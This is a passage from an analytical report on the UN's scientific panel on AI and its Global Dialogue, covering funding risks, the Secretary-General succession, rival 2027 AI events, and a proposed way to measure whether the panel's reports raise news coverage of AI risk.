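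They changed the rules on 30 June. Until then, the UN had to return unspent funds to governments, even money it had never received because governments often pay their contributions late or only in part. Under the new method, which is on trial, the UN returns unspent funds only if it has the cash. This should make a sudden stop in the UN's work less likely, but it doesn't oblige governments to pay and sets nothing aside for the Panel.

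The Panel costs little to run. Its members are unpaid, and while they were writing the first report most of them met two or three times a week, largely online. They also met in person in Madrid in April. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Spain had offered to host the first in-person meeting. Bengio told the General Assembly that the Madrid meeting had been vital for agreeing on the report's structure, and he asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings.

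A shortage of money would therefore probably reduce the Panel's output before ending it. The resolution requires the annual report, so the optional briefs would be the easiest to cut. Translation, already limited for the full July report, could be reduced too. Both cuts would save little and make it harder for the Panel to reach general newspapers in many countries several times a year.

Private and government donors can fill some of the gap. Between January 2021 and November 2024 the digital office's predecessor received 5.3 million dollars in voluntary contributions, but two donors, the European Union and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, gave 62 per cent of it. If the Panel's funding is similarly concentrated, it could lose a meeting or some staff when a single donor changes its plans. Private money also makes more stories like the one in Byline Times about donors' ties to AI companies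 likely.

The IPCC's finances are also worrying. According to PINA, a Pacific news service, an IPCC official told climate delegates in June 2026 that the organisation had received only 19 per cent of its approved budget for the year.

### A new Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 after ten years. On 4 December, AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that the Security Council had not recommended any of the eight candidates to succeed him. The UN Charter does not cover a failure to agree on a successor, according to Massoud's *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* (2026). The new Secretary-General is due to start on 1 January 2027 and will have to deal with internal reforms and funding trouble, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*.

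The change matters for attention because Guterres did much of the publicity himself. A successor with a budget crisis to manage may reasonably spend the first months on other subjects. The new Secretary-General may also replace Amandeep Gill, the special envoy who coordinates the Panel's secretariat.

As a permanent member of the Security Council, the United States can veto any candidate for Secretary-General, so the next one will be someone it can at least tolerate. The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members. The successor won't necessarily oppose the Panel, but candidates have had little reason to make global AI governance a central promise.

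The Panel could manage without an enthusiastic Secretary-General for a while. Bengio and Ressa are famous enough to launch a report themselves, and their terms as members run until 2029. The Dialogue is more vulnerable, because so much of its coverage in July came from Guterres's remarks.

### Other events in 2027

Several other AI events may compete with the UN's dates or draw more attention to them. The closest is the successor to the New Delhi summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the Dialogue. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the summit's dates at the first Dialogue, which gave the summit some early publicity.

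The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of carrying out its aims. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) puts the expected cost of the two-day summit at nearly six million Swiss francs, a good deal more than the UN's digital office requested for all of 2026.

The summit will probably also attract more famous people than the Dialogue, as the New Delhi summit did. An editor who can send a reporter to only one of the two meetings would have good reason to choose the summit in Geneva in June.

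More coverage of the summit does not necessarily mean more coverage of risk. Alanoca and Okolo, who criticised the summit series for moving away from safety, hope that Geneva will be a chance to correct this. They also observe that AI safety and ethics groups increasingly meet at separate events around the main programme. The Panel's findings could be discussed there even if the official speeches were mostly about innovation.

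The International AI Safety Report is a closer competitor to the Panel's report. Its first two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, so a third seems likely in early 2027, though that is only a guess from the pattern. If Bengio presents two assessments of much the same research within three months, journalists may treat the later one as a repeat. The Panel could reduce this problem by giving more space to subjects such as children, language and unequal access, but then less of its coverage would be about loss of control.

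China has also created a new institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). China's World AI Conference opened there the next day, with Xi Jinping giving the main speech and Guterres attending. The agenda in Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) starts with innovation and the use of AI across industries and gives prominence to capacity-building.

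The new organisation may draw more political support than news coverage away from the Dialogue. If developing countries can get training, software or computing power through Shanghai, they will have less reason to defend the Dialogue in September. However, the organisation has only 29 signatories, while 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva, and a government can easily take part in both.

The G20, a group of major economies, is a smaller rival for now. Its innovation ministers, including those of the United States and China, agreed on a statement about emerging technologies on 2 September 2026. The Washington Examiner's summary of it mentions pro-innovation policy, workforce development, intellectual property, standards and supply chains, but not AI safety. The G20 presidency changes every year, so AI may be less prominent in 2027.

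A year with many AI meetings and reports helps readers who might otherwise forget about AI risk, and it matters little to them whether a warning comes from the Panel, the International AI Safety Report or a speaker at the Swiss summit. The danger is that editors will tire of AI meetings and cover only the one with the most famous guests, roughly as Hilgartner and Bosk's idea of limited carrying capacity would predict.

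The Dialogue has more to lose than the Panel, because ministers and reporters have to choose which meetings to attend, while the Panel's report can still be useful at other meetings. For example, a journalist at the Geneva summit on 21 June could bring the report new attention by using its figures to question a company executive. The civil society coalitions want stronger links between the Dialogue and the summit series, and a presentation by the Panel Co-Chairs at the June summit would be an easy way to start.

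### Lapse, quiet routine or recurring news

By the end of 2027, it should be possible to tell whether the UN's cycle is lapsing, has settled into a routine that few people outside the UN notice, or is regularly bringing AI risk back into the news.

| Course | Signs from April to August 2027 | Signs from September to December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | No full report by 3 May, or only a short update; far fewer delegations than in Geneva | Open disagreement over the mandate; no date or Dialogue Co-Chairs for 2028; no staff for the next report |
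| Quiet routine | Report and Dialogue on time; *R* close to 1; stories mostly on UN websites, in specialist publications and in the Dialogue Co-Chairs' own countries | Renewal in a sentence or by default; a date for 2028; little press coverage of the review |
| Recurring news | *R* well above 1 around the report's release; stories about risk in general news outlets in many countries | Another rise around the review; journalists and leaders cite the Panel at events that the UN does not run |

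The cycle seems most likely to continue as a quiet routine, because that requires no new agreement and little money. A complete lapse by the end of 2027 is very unlikely, since the members' terms will still have more than a year left then. But if the Panel formally existed and published nothing, it would already have failed to attract public attention.

If the Panel did not deliver its report in May, that would be the most serious warning sign, because the resolution requires the report and the Panel has had plenty of notice. The lack of a date for 2028 would be less alarming. The President of the General Assembly appointed the current Dialogue Co-Chairs less than seven months before their meeting, so the President might not appoint Co-Chairs for a July 2028 Dialogue until early that year.

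Deciding how large *R* must be to count as a real rise is harder. One way is to calculate *R* for the release week and each of the 52 weeks before it, always using the preceding four weeks as the baseline. Suppose only two of the earlier weeks have a higher *R* than the release week. A release week that was no different from other weeks would rank in the top three of the 53 about 6 per cent of the time, so this result would be fairly good evidence that something unusual had happened. Before crediting the Panel, researchers would still have to remove stories about any AI accident that week and rank the weeks again.

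The same count is still possible for July 2026 because newspaper archives keep the stories. The first release came before the public knew about the Hugging Face breach, so the July figures should be easier to interpret than September's. Without the July figures, a high *R* in 2027 would show that coverage rose once, but not that the rise recurs.
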